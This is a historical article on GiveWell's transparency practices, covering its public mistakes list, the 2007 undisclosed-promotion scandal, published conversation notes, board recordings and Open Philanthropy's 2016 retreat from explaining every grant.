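# GiveWell's transparency practices: published mistakes, conversation notes and open board meetings

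## 2007 to 2012: GiveWell begins to publish its reasoning, errors and conversations

GiveWell is an American nonprofit organisation that researches charities and recommends a small number to donors. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld published its first business plan in April 2007, under the legal name Clear Fund, although *Timeline of GiveWell* (Sánchez, 2017) dates the founding to 2006. GiveWell describes its mission as finding outstanding giving opportunities and publishing the full details of its analysis to help donors decide where to give. Besides its research, it later published a list of its own errors, notes from its calls with experts and charities, and recordings of its board meetings.

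At first GiveWell gave out grants. It had no record of influencing donors, so it could not promise charities anything in return for being reviewed. Karnofsky later explained on the discussion forum LessWrong that GiveWell therefore invited charities to apply for money, on condition that their application materials became public. Recommendations soon mattered more than grants. GiveWell tracked about $1 million in donations to its top charities in 2009 and $9.57 million in 2012.

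In 2011 GiveWell launched GiveWell Labs, a research arm open to giving opportunities of any kind in any sector. Its main partner was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, separated from GiveWell in June 2017 and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Good Ventures provided much of the money it directed throughout this time.

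### The argument for openness

In late December 2007, Karnofsky made the case for publishing data and reasoning in a GiveWell blog post, *Transparency, measurement, humility*. Karnofsky argued that deciding where to give is hard because it takes many judgment calls and several kinds of thinking. GiveWell's staff "can always be wrong", however much they learn and however hard they work. Outsiders may see what the staff have missed, but only if they can read the data and the reasons. A foundation that keeps both confidential gives up this means of correction, which Karnofsky called arrogance, using Bill Gates as the example. Karnofsky argued for measurement in a similar way, saying that a charity too busy to measure its results is assuming that it already knows them. Karnofsky used "humility" to mean testing one's views against other people's ideas and against evidence, which had little to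 do with a modest tone.

Readers objected within hours. One pointed out that Gates could keep his reasons from the public without deciding alone, because he had advisers, staff and a wide circle of experts. Another expected that any open invitation to advise a rich donor would attract so much fraud and so many bad ideas that finding the good ones would not be worth the effort. Karnofsky conceded that Gates was a poor example and that the post had overstated the value of feedback. The post had also neglected a second reason for openness, which was that individual donors could use what foundations had learned if foundations published it.

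A published review may help a donor to choose even if no outsider ever corrects it, so it can serve one of the two reasons without the other. This was roughly GiveWell's situation for its first two years. GiveWell later listed as a shortcoming that its website drew too little substantive feedback between December 2007 and December 2009. Many people wrote to offer support or suggest a charity, but few criticised the content of the reviews. GiveWell partly blamed the reviews, which were thorough but too dense to engage with.

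### The undisclosed promotion of December 2007

GiveWell received its first wave of press coverage in late 2007. Alliance magazine noted that the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and CNBC all featured it on 20 December. On 31 December, Karnofsky published an apology, GiveWell's *I had a lapse in judgment, did a horrible thing* (2007). He had used an old account on Ask MetaFilter, a community question-and-answer site, to ask where to find a good charity, and had then opened a new account, "Holden0", to recommend GiveWell. He had also written two blog comments and ten emails under a name that did not identify him, and many comments signed "Holden" that did not mention that he had founded GiveWell. Karnofsky said he wanted people to judge the recommendation on its merits instead of dismissing it as a founder's plug.

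Some commenters gave Karnofsky credit for confessing so quickly. Others thought he had gone too easy on himself. A MetaFilter moderator did not believe his claim that he had never meant to hide his link to GiveWell. Another reader wrote that the ten emails were worse than anonymous because they had gone out from a colleague's account, as Karnofsky had admitted on MetaFilter. Several were angrier about the disguised attacks on other organisations, including the rival evaluator Charity Navigator.

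The board met by conference call on 3 January 2008 and removed Karnofsky as executive director and board secretary, but kept him on as a program officer. In its public statement, GiveWell (2008), the board called the misrepresentation "indefensible", promised a policy requiring staff and directors to disclose their affiliation, and offered refunds to everyone who had donated since 1 December. It also announced a financial penalty without giving the amount, and readers immediately asked how an organisation that prided itself on transparency could withhold the figure.

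Hassenfeld's part came out more slowly. According to GiveWell's *Updated* (2008), published on 11 January, Hassenfeld had told the board that Monday about a comment posted under the name "Talia" on 31 December, the day of Karnofsky's apology. The board fined him $5,000. In a later Q&A, GiveWell disclosed that Karnofsky's fine was also $5,000. It said that half of the combined $10,000 paid for Karnofsky's professional development and the other half was added to GiveWell's grants.

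GiveWell also published 70 minutes of audio from the emergency meeting, with the agenda and the documents that the directors had used. When a reader asked whether the board knew about other undisclosed comments by Hassenfeld, he was referred to the thirty-third minute of the recording. GiveWell's *Clear Fund Board Meeting* records that the board, on the advice of counsel, cut the executive session from the audio, starting at the fifty-second minute. The directors discussed staff performance in that session, so the public could hear them go over the facts but could only read the reasoning behind the penalties in a written statement.

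GiveWell had started recording its board meetings before the scandal. On 27 December, four days before the apology, a reader named Carl Shulman praised GiveWell in a comment for taping one. GiveWell continued publishing board audio until 2020.

### When the mistakes page began

There is little evidence that GiveWell started its public list of mistakes in response to this episode. When GiveWell describes its response to the undisclosed promotion, it names the apology, the notice to donors, the board meeting, the penalties and closer oversight by the board, but not the list.

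A more ordinary origin for the mistakes page, GiveWell's June 2008 review of its first year, is better documented. The review's summary table grades each goal and has a column headed "Concerns and shortcomings". Publicity got a C because inappropriate marketing had damaged GiveWell's reputation "(justifiably)". Research got a B+, with the remark that the process had taken twice as long as expected and had often frustrated charities. The promotion scandal was thus one item in a general self-assessment, and the later mistakes page is also a general self-assessment.

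A separate page existed by early 2010, when GiveWell referred to its "shortcomings page" in a blog post. Late that year Karnofsky told LessWrong readers that the list was one click from the main navigation bar and included the astroturfing (promotion disguised as spontaneous public support). The wording of the early entries suggests that the page probably took shape between mid-2009 and early 2010, though an earlier and shorter version may have existed. GiveWell now labels its response to one mistake of June 2007 as "posted 2007", but in the 2015 version of that entry it mentioned a "recent research report" on international aid, published in July 2009. In other entries, GiveWell referred to November 2009 and March 2010 as the present.

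At least some of GiveWell's critics read its list of mistakes. In the MetaFilter thread *Is Givewell still on MeFi's black list?* (April 2011), one member called the mistakes "pretty significant" and connected them with an old complaint that GiveWell's application process demanded too much work from small charities.

### Conversation notes

In the comments on the humility post, Shulman had also pointed out that GiveWell could share written exchanges with every donor, but could share spoken ones only by taping and transcribing them, which was cumbersome. This was a minor problem while GiveWell worked mostly from grant applications and academic papers, which it could post, but it grew as more people agreed to talk. The oldest call in GiveWell's archive of notes is one with Prabhat Jha, director of the Centre for Global Health Research, on 30 September 2008. GiveWell dates the regular practice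 to 2009.

GiveWell's *Sharing notes from conversations* describes how the procedure developed. At first, staff wrote up informative calls, then asked the other person for permission to publish the notes, with the chance to edit them first. This worked with VisionSpring, an eyeglasses charity, in 2009, but in a couple of other cases the request was an unpleasant surprise. People complained that they had spoken frankly because they did not know GiveWell would want to publish anything, and that they now felt "ambushed". The offer of edits did not resolve the complaint, since they had already told GiveWell things they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

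GiveWell therefore began to ask permission before every call. It also tidied its notes before sending them out, which made approval more likely and saved the other person work. This shifted the work to GiveWell's staff, and it was hard to delegate because whoever wrote the notes generally had to have been on the call. Posting recordings would have avoided the writing, but most people disliked the idea when GiveWell raised it, although the economist William Easterly was among those who agreed.

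GiveWell's solution was to record calls for internal use only and have one staff member write them up. Interviewees disliked full transcripts because they had to read and correct so much text, so GiveWell settled on concise notes of the main points. With Good Ventures, which adopted the same procedure, it drafted a standard request for the email scheduling the call. In it, GiveWell explained that it wanted to post notes so that others could learn from its work. Interviewees could mark anything as confidential, change anything, or refuse publication altogether after seeing the notes, because "we never want to create a disincentive for people to speak frankly". GiveWell asked separately for permission to record.

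GiveWell judged that the vast majority of its conversations at the time led to public notes, and that the staff time and loss of goodwill involved were manageable. It did not report the number of refusals.

The veto protects the person on the call and, in turn, GiveWell's access to information. A charity's director can discuss a failing programme or an unreliable partner without first working out how each sentence would look in public, because the worst outcome is that the notes aren't published. Edits can also make the notes more accurate, since people correct mistakes and add details they had forgotten.

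GiveWell states on the archive page that everyone involved approved the notes and that some sets were edited to correct errors, add material or remove confidential information. The published notes therefore show what people were willing to make public, which may differ from what they said. Many interviewees ran charities that GiveWell was assessing, and they had an obvious reason to delete doubts about their own programmes or criticism of a colleague's, even though such remarks are useful to donors. GiveWell's staff still knew what had been cut, so their judgment could rest partly on information that no outside reader could examine. To that extent, the procedure fell short of the 2007 argument that the reasons themselves should be open to challenge.

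### Disputes over disclosure

The hardest disputes of these years were with grant applicants, who had money at stake and no such veto. On 25 November 2009 GiveWell published a blog post about the Acumen Fund, a nonprofit that invests in businesses serving poor people. The post paraphrased what Acumen's representatives had said while applying to GiveWell for funding. One of them complained of a "bait and switch", saying GiveWell had used the application as a pretext to gather material for a negative article. GiveWell denied this, saying it had hoped Acumen would be a strong applicant and would have written a similar post if Acumen had declined to talk. But it accepted that it had handled the matter badly. It had not shown Acumen the post beforehand, because it thought it was only paraphrasing general statements, and it had given the impression that sharing more information can lead to worse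 coverage.

GiveWell's defence may well be true, but it does little to solve the problem. Other charities could see that Acumen had answered questions and then found its answers in a critical article, but they couldn't compare that article with the one GiveWell would have written if Acumen had stayed silent.

A second dispute arose from a funding round that ran from August to December 2009 and offered $250,000 for economic empowerment programmes in sub-Saharan Africa. Public disclosure was a condition of applying. GiveWell had tried to make this extremely clear but failed with a minority of applicants, which led to confrontations. It let those charities withhold their materials and even the fact that they had applied. It also considered publishing a page about each charity before accepting any documents from it, so that, as with the calls, the terms would be clear before anyone disclosed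 anything.

Carelessness caused other failures. In November 2012 a staff member checked every conversation that GiveWell had published and found two cases in which it had posted a version of the notes that the other party had not yet approved. GiveWell apologised to both organisations, began keeping private and publishable versions in separate folders, and assigned someone to check the published notes weekly. The first three checks found no problems. GiveWell did not say how many sets of notes it had published by then, so the error rate is unknown. The audit also missed an earlier mistake. In May 2009 Jessica Gottlieb, who worked on a project called Millions Saved, had let GiveWell post a recording on condition that it remove some personal references. An email address and a suggestion that GiveWell speak to a particular person stayed in, and nobody at GiveWell noticed until February 2014.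 GiveWell's logs recorded no downloads in the previous year.

Separate folders can stop staff from uploading the wrong file, but they do not change the incentive that the Acumen dispute exposed. If an evaluator publishes what a charity discloses and uses it to criticise the charity, other charities have a reason to disclose less. The evaluator then has less to publish and makes worse judgments. GiveWell wrote that it continued to struggle with this balance and did not expect to find a solution in every case.

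GiveWell tried to give charities a reason to disclose their failures. In an early 2010 post, it told them that the simplest way to improve their rating was to publish a case study of a failed programme. Doctors Without Borders had earned one star by doing so. GiveWell dropped star ratings later in 2010 because it concluded that they gave people the wrong impression of its views. In July 2010 it also resolved to show groups drafts of anything they might see as negative, including blog posts, so that they could suggest corrections of fact and tone.

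In the spring of 2011 GiveWell was in long exchanges with about ten promising charities. It later admitted that it had often spent "a great deal of time" negotiating the wording of reviews, even though most of these charities looked unlikely to earn a top rating. From June it promised each charity only one call and one reading of its documents before drafting a review. This change allowed GiveWell to consider and contact nearly 100 charities in 2011, but left it with a large backlog of unwritten reviews by February 2012.

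Karnofsky applied the same expectations to GiveWell Labs, making accountability one of its five main criteria for funding. A project could fail, but GiveWell had to be able to recognise the failure, document it and discuss it in public.

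## 2013 to 2017: Open Philanthropy decides not to explain every grant

In August 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, asked Karnofsky why so few organisations published their reasoning as GiveWell did. Karnofsky answered, in *Holden Karnofsky on Transparent Research Analyses*, that this was partly because other people had to agree to it and partly because it took a lot of work. He said that writing up its thinking took "maybe half" of GiveWell's research time, so in some sense the staff could have learned twice as much by keeping what they learned to themselves.

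Karnofsky still thought the time was well spent, for the sake of GiveWell's own staff as well as outside readers. GiveWell used to write up its research once it seemed finished, but the staff kept having to reopen it because, as they tried to make their case, they remembered issues they had lost sight of. They therefore began writing as they went along. New employees could also learn from the old write-ups. Karnofsky said he would want to spend almost as much time on write-ups even if no outsider could read them. If so, publishing added fairly little work for GiveWell in 2013, since it would have done most of the writing anyway. By 2016 this was no longer true of Open Philanthropy, which had started to produce its internal and public write-ups separately.

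### Spot-checking

Karnofsky believed very few people had read everything GiveWell published. Readers could instead gain confidence by tracing a few claims to their sources, and GiveWell built its charity reviews for this kind of spot-checking. Every statement was supposed to show its basis, even if that was only a guess. Footnotes generally included the key quotation as well as the reference, and GiveWell kept copies of web sources in case the originals changed or disappeared. These pages rarely started a discussion by themselves, because people felt they had no time to evaluate so much material. Most engagement came through the blog, conference calls and events, where GiveWell raised a topic and invited questions.

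A year later, Karnofsky (2014) explained in *Challenges of Transparency* that spot-checking requires a publisher to keep quality fairly even throughout, because readers may test any claim. Suppose one claim in twenty is wrong. A reader who checks ten at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one error, and twenty readers who each check three at random have about a 95% chance between them. Scattered checks can therefore expose a careless publisher if readers can recognise an error and tell others about it.

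GiveWell's reputation depended on passing such checks, so it hesitated to publish anything it had not thought through and worded carefully. It put most public pages through a "vet", in which a staff member who had not written the page checked the support for each statement. Giving decisions also involve guesswork, which is hard to write about without losing credibility. One funder told Karnofsky that they kept quiet because the reasoning behind their grants was not up to academic standards. GiveWell published its guesses and labelled them as such.

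### Negotiating with grantees

If a charity GiveWell had recommended fell short, GiveWell could hardly give an honest account of its own misjudgment without describing the charity's failure, and good organisations might avoid an evaluator that exposed them. GiveWell therefore sent prospective grantees examples of what it had written about others, and often tried to agree on a first write-up before going ahead. Showing them drafts sometimes led to weeks or months of negotiation. GiveWell was also preparing a more formal procedure, based on an agreement it had negotiated with the Pew Charitable Trusts.

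Grantees had the right to withdraw non-public information at any time, including the fact that they had taken part. A charity being considered for a top rating could often leave the process and have GiveWell publish a page saying only that it had declined to participate. Some charities left early and others left after seeing a draft review, so a donor reading such a page could not tell whether the charity had refused at the outset or had disliked GiveWell's assessment. Spot-checking does not help, because readers can only test the claims that remain published.

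The practice also took a lot of work because it was unfamiliar. Grantees were used to funders asking for a budget or proof of charitable status, but requests to publish surprised them and made them cautious, and senior staff on both sides often had to talk the requests through. Karnofsky thought the same openness would take far less effort if it were even moderately common.

In 2007 he had called foundations arrogant for keeping their reasoning confidential, but by 2014 he no longer found their silence puzzling. He still thought the benefits of openness outweighed the drawbacks, partly because grantees often corrected GiveWell on key points while negotiating over drafts. But he added that GiveWell would seriously consider dropping its emphasis on transparency if it came to believe it could do more good that way.

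### The change of September 2016

Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote in depth about most of its grants. When it decided against a detailed write-up, it linked to a standing page explaining that it sometimes skipped write-ups because they took up scarce staff time and some grantees were uncomfortable with what it would want to say.

Karnofsky had already begun to separate funding decisions from public explanations that April, in an essay on Open Philanthropy's "hits-based giving". A funder taking this approach will back a project with a more than 90% chance of failure if success would be valuable enough. In Karnofsky's example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The case for a grant that will probably fail may rest on scattered knowledge that is hard to summarise. Karnofsky feared that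 staff who were thinking ahead to the public write-up would avoid such grants. Open Philanthropy's staff therefore recommended grants in internal documents, and other employees turned these into public pages after decision-makers had approved the basic ideas.

He also set a lower standard for those pages. Readers should be able to understand the main arguments for and against a grant, its key premises, how Open Philanthropy had reached its decision, and how they could form a confident view of their own. They might still be unsure whether the grant was good. Karnofsky warned individual donors that these write-ups, unlike GiveWell's, would not always give them enough reason to take the funder at its word.

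This required more trust from readers, and the same essay gave them some reasons for caution. Karnofsky wrote that he lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some programme officers were friends with many of their best potential advisers and grantees, and it was sometimes hard to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it. Staff were supposed to tell decision-makers about relevant connections. But in August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with partner organisations, which made it harder for readers to take them into account.

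Karnofsky's main example of a hard case to explain was AI. In May 2016 he published two posts on why the risks of advanced AI deserved to be a major priority. They took him more than 70 hours, plus the time of many other people, and gave only a broad outline. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* he put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more, meaning AI that would bring about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The estimate drew on published surveys and trends, but also on confidential conversations and a list of unsolved problems that technical advisers had compiled but not yet released. Karnofsky told readers that he could not realistically aim to be highly convincing, because so many undocumented conversations had informed his view. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*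 he presented the cause as a risk worth taking and saw "much room for debate" about giving it such priority.

Karnofsky (2016) announced the change of policy on 16 September in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*. He still wanted funders to discuss their research, reasoning, results and mistakes in public. But he no longer thought Open Philanthropy should aim for near-comprehensive information sharing, which means explaining every decision in enough detail for outsiders to understand and criticise it.

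He thought that was still the right aim for GiveWell. GiveWell exists mainly to advise the public, and it offers its openness as a key reason to follow the advice. It also looks for charities it can recommend on the basis of information that it can publish and readers can verify. Open Philanthropy had dropped this requirement so that it could consider a wider range of grants, especially risky ones. As its staff learned more from specialists, their reasons for grants became harder to explain efficiently. Publishing explanations also became less useful, because general readers saw only part of the case and sent few helpful criticisms. The staff relied instead on people who already knew the subject.

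Some of the new subjects were also controversial. Opponents could use a write-up of a policy grant to anticipate what the grantee would do next, and staff might face harassment. Work on AI could make the funder look alarmist to some people and obsessed with technology to others. Karnofsky thought that Open Philanthropy had largely managed these risks, but that doing so took a lot of time and care.

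The separate write-ups gave programme officers more time for their main work, but a public page now needed additional staff and no longer served as the internal record. In 2013 Karnofsky had defended writing largely because it improved GiveWell's own thinking. Open Philanthropy could now get much of that benefit from documents that outsiders never saw, so his argument, though a good one for writing things down, was a much weaker one for publishing them.

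Karnofsky described the immediate changes as relatively minor, since practice had been shifting for some years:

| Practice | Policy from September 2016 |
|---|---|
| Detailed grant pages | No longer the default, though many continue, especially for grants that illustrate the strategy or would interest readers |
| Grants database | Continues, in most cases with the date, amount, recipient and focus area |
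| Conversation notes | Continue where they would interest or help readers and the interviewee is comfortable; programme officers tend not to publish notes from talks with close contacts |
| Focus-area pages, annual reviews, posts on major changes of mind | Continue |
| Further information | Staff may share it privately with people they trust to keep it confidential |
| The word "transparency" | Gives way to "openness" and "information sharing" |

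The rule on notes clearly reduced what Open Philanthropy published. Around 2014, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the organisation had published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert. The new default for grant pages probably mattered more. Open Philanthropy had previously treated a missing write-up as an exception that needed explaining, and had a page for that purpose, but it could now leave out the details without saying why.

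Open Philanthropy could also delay publishing a grant's date, amount and recipient if these details might reveal its tactics on a contested issue, invite a serious misreading that would take long to correct, or expose it to harassment. The delay would last until it had settled on a good way to communicate about the grant, and Karnofsky set no time limit. He expected such cases to be rare, but outsiders could not check this because they could not count grants missing from the database.

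### The dispute over public comments

In *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, published in February 2017, Karnofsky (2017) returned to his old charge of arrogance, which the critic Vipul Naik had recently quoted. After nearly a decade of inviting outside input, he was "hard-pressed to think of cases" in which a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed the organisation's views. He wrote that its views had changed, but that the valuable criticism came from a fairly small number of well-informed people who followed the work closely and tended to have some relationship with the staff.

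Karnofsky acknowledged that the outside critics might often have been right, and that his organisation might have been at fault for not learning from them. He also suggested that GiveWell's staff had valued public discussion more when they were outsiders desperate for information than they did now, as insiders who could usually get what they wanted. He thought this less flattering explanation accounted for part of his change of mind, though a smaller part than his other reasons. He relied on memory and gave no count of comments or changed decisions. Still, he had begun with high hopes for comments and spent years working to invite them, which makes his disappointment more credible.

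Karnofsky posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter objected in the top-scoring reply that he had mostly weighed the costs and benefits to Open Philanthropy itself. The commenter wrote that academics publish partly to spread knowledge, and that others can learn more from an organisation as it becomes more expert. Several readers agreed from experience. One said that Open Philanthropy's work had saved them months of research, and another said they always started with its conversation notes and short reviews when looking into a new area. Karnofsky answered that he still preferred to publish useful material if it had no significant downsides, and that the most helpful content was seldom the riskiest. He addressed the risks but not the staff time. Even if a funder gets too few useful comments to justify spending seventy hours, the time may still be well spent if several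 readers each save weeks.

Naik argued that GiveWell could not draw broad conclusions about transparency from trying one approach with one kind of content. He compared it with GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Projects there are open by default, at no extra effort, and some attract many corrections from strangers while others attract none. Naik also mentioned committing to a method in advance, as researchers do when they register a study, and releasing data that others can use directly in their own analyses. Karnofsky agreed with these points and said that he had only described his own experience. Six days later he told another commenter that Open Philanthropy had also published lists of questions, asked readers for ideas, and held research discussions by phone and in person. It had therefore tried several ways of asking for comments, but had done less with the alternatives Naik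 suggested.

Naik also thought Karnofsky's recent posts were too vague to criticise. He listed four posts he considered vague, which had received 16 comments in total, and four specific ones from GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, which had received 65. Another reader doubted that this measured quality, since flawed or controversial posts attract comments and solid ones often do not. Naik had also chosen the posts himself, and Karnofsky pointed out that the specific ones were on narrower subjects. The figures are weak evidence about the posts' value, but they do suggest that the number of comments depends partly on how specific a funder's posts are.

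A more basic objection was that publication may itself produce informed critics. One commenter who sided with Karnofsky estimated that 80% of the useful feedback they had received came from 5% of the people who gave any, and expected such people to get in touch anyway. Another reader suggested that they get in touch because the work is public, which lets them read it, become interested, learn the subject, and eventually talk to the staff. A third commenter added that Karnofsky would then no longer count them as members of the public. Public comments could therefore look nearly useless even if publication had produced most of the good critics.

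Karnofsky replied that this had happened in some cases. In the essay he had said that public writing helped Open Philanthropy connect with people who might later become informed critics, and had wondered how the next generation would develop if all substantive conversations took place offline. But he thought this required publishing only enough to interest people who might help, which is much less than explaining every grant. Nobody in the discussion had evidence of how the existing insiders had first found the work, or how much they had needed to read before they had anything useful to say.

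Karnofsky also told Naik that public discussion had done Open Philanthropy little harm so far and had on balance improved its reputation. The harm he wanted to avoid was mostly harm he expected less careful writing to cause.

### Reasoning transparency

By late 2017 Muehlhauser was working at Open Philanthropy. On 1 December he published a guide to what the organisation called "reasoning transparency". Muehlhauser (2017) began with a question that a reader might have about any analysis: how far should it change my mind? To answer it, the reader needs to know how the author did the research, what shortcuts the author took, and how sure the author is of each claim. Muehlhauser made three main recommendations:

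- Open with a summary of the main conclusions, linked to the sections that support them.
- Indicate which considerations matter most to those conclusions.
- Indicate how confident you are in each major claim and what kind of support you have for it.

He also advised writers, where possible, to give quotations and page numbers, share data and code, archive their sources, and publish transcripts or summaries of their conversations. He added that conversation summaries often take too much time and that some experts will speak frankly only if they remain anonymous.

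His example was GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that funds insecticide-treated bed nets. The review opens with a linked summary and describes how GiveWell did its research. Nearly every substantive claim has an endnote or some other sign of its basis, and many of the 125 endnotes give the supporting quotation or calculation. GiveWell also lists its unresolved questions and links to a separate summary of the evidence that bed nets work. Muehlhauser called this a relatively "extreme" model that would not be worthwhile for most analysts.

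Most of his advice was therefore about easier ways to help the reader. A writer who has not read the original studies can say so, as Muehlhauser did in a report on insomnia: "Supposedly (I haven't checked)". For another review, the writer said that it had taken less than an hour. Muehlhauser also criticised himself for not making clear, in his report on carbohydrates and obesity, that randomised trials were the main basis for its conclusion.

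One of Muehlhauser's examples came from Karnofsky's first AI post, in which Karnofsky said his view drew on undocumented conversations. Readers could not examine those conversations, so the post fell short of near-comprehensive sharing. Muehlhauser still used it as a model because it told readers how much of the argument they had to take on trust. The aim was now to make each published analysis easy to assess, rather than to disclose the reasons for every decision. An organisation can meet this standard while publishing nothing about most of its grants.

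When the guide later appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, some readers praised it for helping them judge how much weight to give a claim. Others thought it suited analytical questions better than whole worldviews, or that it made writing take more work. The sharpest critic saw no value in authors' statements of their own confidence, which readers cannot verify, and warned that a long list of citations can make a bad argument look rigorous if nobody checks them.

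The warning about citations applies to spot-checking in general, which only works if some readers do check. The complaint about confidence applies more to words such as "plausible" than to precise forecasts. In the insomnia report, for instance, Muehlhauser claimed to have found a fairly complete list of about 70 systematic reviews. He made this testable in a footnote, where he wrote that he was 70% confident he had missed fewer than five reviews that met certain criteria. A sceptical reader could search for the missing reviews, and by testing enough such statements could find out whether Muehlhauser's 70% claims were right about 70% of the time.

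## 2018 to 2026: GiveWell replaces recordings and most notes with written reports

GiveWell still aimed to share nearly all its information, a goal Open Philanthropy gave up in 2016, but GiveWell changed what it published. It stopped releasing board recordings after the August 2020 meeting, and in October 2023 it decided to publish fewer conversation notes. It came to rely instead on written answers to its directors' questions, a public page for each grant and, from 2025, reviews of how past grants turned out.

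### Board recordings

Before releasing a recording, GiveWell removed remarks that were both easily misinterpreted and insignificant, that would break a promise of confidentiality, or that concerned individual staff, possible hires or legal matters. It then stated how much it had cut, but not the reason for each cut. For the July 2019 meeting, GiveWell reported sixteen removals totalling 26 minutes and 9 seconds, and published a recording of 1 hour, 17 minutes and 42 seconds. If that length excludes the cuts, about a quarter of the meeting is missing. For August 2020, GiveWell reported three removals totalling 9 minutes and 10 seconds.

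At least a few people listened closely to the recordings. Issa Rice published a rough transcript, *June 2016 GiveWell board meeting* (2016), because audio is hard to search and hardly anyone seemed to discuss the meetings. Rice thought that some directors challenged Karnofsky and Hassenfeld better than many public critics did. One director complained that the budget presentation did not allow meaningful oversight, and Hassenfeld agreed. After a pause in the recording, the board unanimously raised the two founders' salaries from $150,000 to $175,000. Karnofsky had told the directors that more thorough research on comparable salaries would only have led to a higher figure. Another listener, who listened to two meetings, still could not see why the board thought the rise reasonable, since the directors had hardly discussed whether either founder would leave without it.

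In 2021 GiveWell gave three reasons for ending the recordings. It thought the audio added little to people's overall understanding of its work, because board meetings deal with a few issues in depth. Removing sensitive passages took time, and GiveWell suspected that recording for publication had slightly harmed the discussions. It gave no figures for staff hours or listeners. The first reason is sound if the public mainly wants an overview. But Rice and the listener who asked about salaries wanted to know how hard the directors pressed the executives, and a long discussion of a few issues is good evidence of that.

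GiveWell now tries to send the directors nearly everything they need to know in writing before each meeting. The directors reply with questions, GiveWell answers in writing, and the meeting covers whatever remains. GiveWell publishes the exchange with redactions. *Responses to Board comments*, from August 2023, gives each director's first name, whereas Rice often could not tell who was speaking in the recordings. Tim, the chair, found it odd that an organisation so focused on numbers still had no report on its 2022 donations. GiveWell admitted that it had been wrong to promise the report for that meeting, but did not consider the delay a meaningful transparency problem. It also told the directors that it had expected Open Philanthropy's support to fall from $350 million in 2022 to about $50 million in 2025.

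This exchange is easier to search than audio, and probably more informative about GiveWell's finances. But GiveWell does not mark every redaction, so readers can no longer tell how much is missing, and they learn little about the live discussion. Tim noted that the directors had discussed things in February 2023 that were in neither the documents nor the minutes, and suggested keeping fuller, private minutes. A GiveWell employee offered to take more detailed notes. Tim also wondered how the board could "credibly signal good governance in this mode". GiveWell replied that the directors' considerations made sense and asked whether they would like to meet in person.

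The document lists for two meetings (GiveWell, 2025; GiveWell, 2026) give an idea of what GiveWell now withholds. The counts include agendas and attachments. GiveWell published the minutes of both meetings separately.

| Meeting | Published without marked redactions | Published with redactions | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 5, including the audited accounts and the chief executive's job description | 11, including the benchmarking of the chief executive's pay and the answers to directors' comments | 2, both summaries of risks to GiveWell |
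| October 2025 | 5, including changes to GiveWell's mission and values | 9, including the budget and the chief executive's performance review | 5, including the chief executive's self-evaluation, the staff pay review and the full staff survey |

There is good reason to withhold a self-evaluation, because few people would write one candidly if it were going to be published. The risk summaries matter more to outsiders, who cannot judge whether the directors are worrying about the right things without knowing which risks GiveWell has told them to worry about.

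### Three directors leave

Three directors, Rob Reich, Brigid Slipka and Tom Rutledge, left the board in April 2019, while GiveWell was still publishing its recordings. Reich and Slipka wrote public letters. Hassenfeld responded that he understood their concerns and agreed that the board had to play a serious role in governance, but believed a smaller board would be more focused and engaged.

Milan Griffes, a former GiveWell employee, put five questions to GiveWell and posted them with its answers in *Why did three GiveWell board members resign in April 2019?* (Griffes 2019). GiveWell said that no particular event had led to the smaller board, that every director except Hassenfeld was responsible for holding it to account, and that it would consider adding seats case by case. It would not say whether the three had offered to resign or been asked to, because it considered this private. When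 asked why the recording of the April meeting was not public, GiveWell said it would publish the recording after the usual delay.

GiveWell had published the recording by July. Griffes listened to all of it and found no discussion of the resignations. The three had apparently left before the meeting, where the remaining directors voted to reduce the number of seats. GiveWell had followed its normal practice, but the recording was of little use because the important conversations had taken place elsewhere.

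The older audio is more helpful. In Rice's transcript of the June 2016 meeting, a director is unsure what he is supposed to achieve on the board and asks whether it is meant as a sounding board for the two executives. So at least one director was questioning the board's role almost three years before the departures, though this does not establish why anyone left.

### Fewer notes and more grant pages

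In October 2023, GiveWell announced in *Notes from Research Conversations* that it would publish full notes less often. It argued that the notes were less important now that its grant pages and programme reviews explained what it believed and why. It would continue to cite conversations on those pages.

For donors, this is a good argument. Notes record what one person said, and readers have to work out how it affected GiveWell's decision. A grant page gives the decision, with the main assumptions, the estimated cost-effectiveness and the largest uncertainties. In June 2025, for example, GiveWell published *New Incentives — Extension of Support in Northern Nigeria*, which covers a March 2025 grant to a charity that pays caregivers small sums to have children vaccinated.

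Public notes let readers compare GiveWell's claims with wording that the interviewee approved, and see any qualifications that GiveWell left out. Without them, readers have only GiveWell's paraphrase. For example, GiveWell's December 2025 report *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* describes an arrangement in the Democratic Republic of Congo by which bed nets left over from mass campaigns go to routine health services, which later replace them. According to the report, the Against Malaria Foundation thinks this saves transport costs. Readers cannot tell from that summary what GiveWell asked or whether the charity had any doubts. Without notes, other researchers also lose a starting point for work in new areas.

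GiveWell cut back on notes while its staff were meeting more people. According to the same report, staff spent 240 days at conferences and on site visits in 2024, up from 60 in 2023. GiveWell's research probably now depends more on conversations, but outsiders can read notes from fewer of them.

Grant pages can also be hard to use. Giving What We Can, which encourages charitable giving, assessed GiveWell and similar groups in *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025). It credited GiveWell with progress on transparency since 2023 but still wanted the grant evaluations to be easier to follow and the subjective inputs to be better justified. GiveWell concedes that its grant pages are long and complex, and that people who are not researchers often cannot follow its research publications.

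### What goes on the mistakes page

The mistakes page, as updated in November 2025, has 11 major and 32 smaller entries. They range from poor phone lines to a 2021 forecast that GiveWell would carry over about $110 million for later grants, far more than it did. GiveWell includes errors that could affect how people see its work and its reliability, especially preventable ones that may have affected its decisions or might make donors reconsider giving to it. It leaves out missteps that mainly reduced its productivity or growth, and small research errors that it has corrected, so the number of entries doesn't show how often GiveWell makes mistakes.

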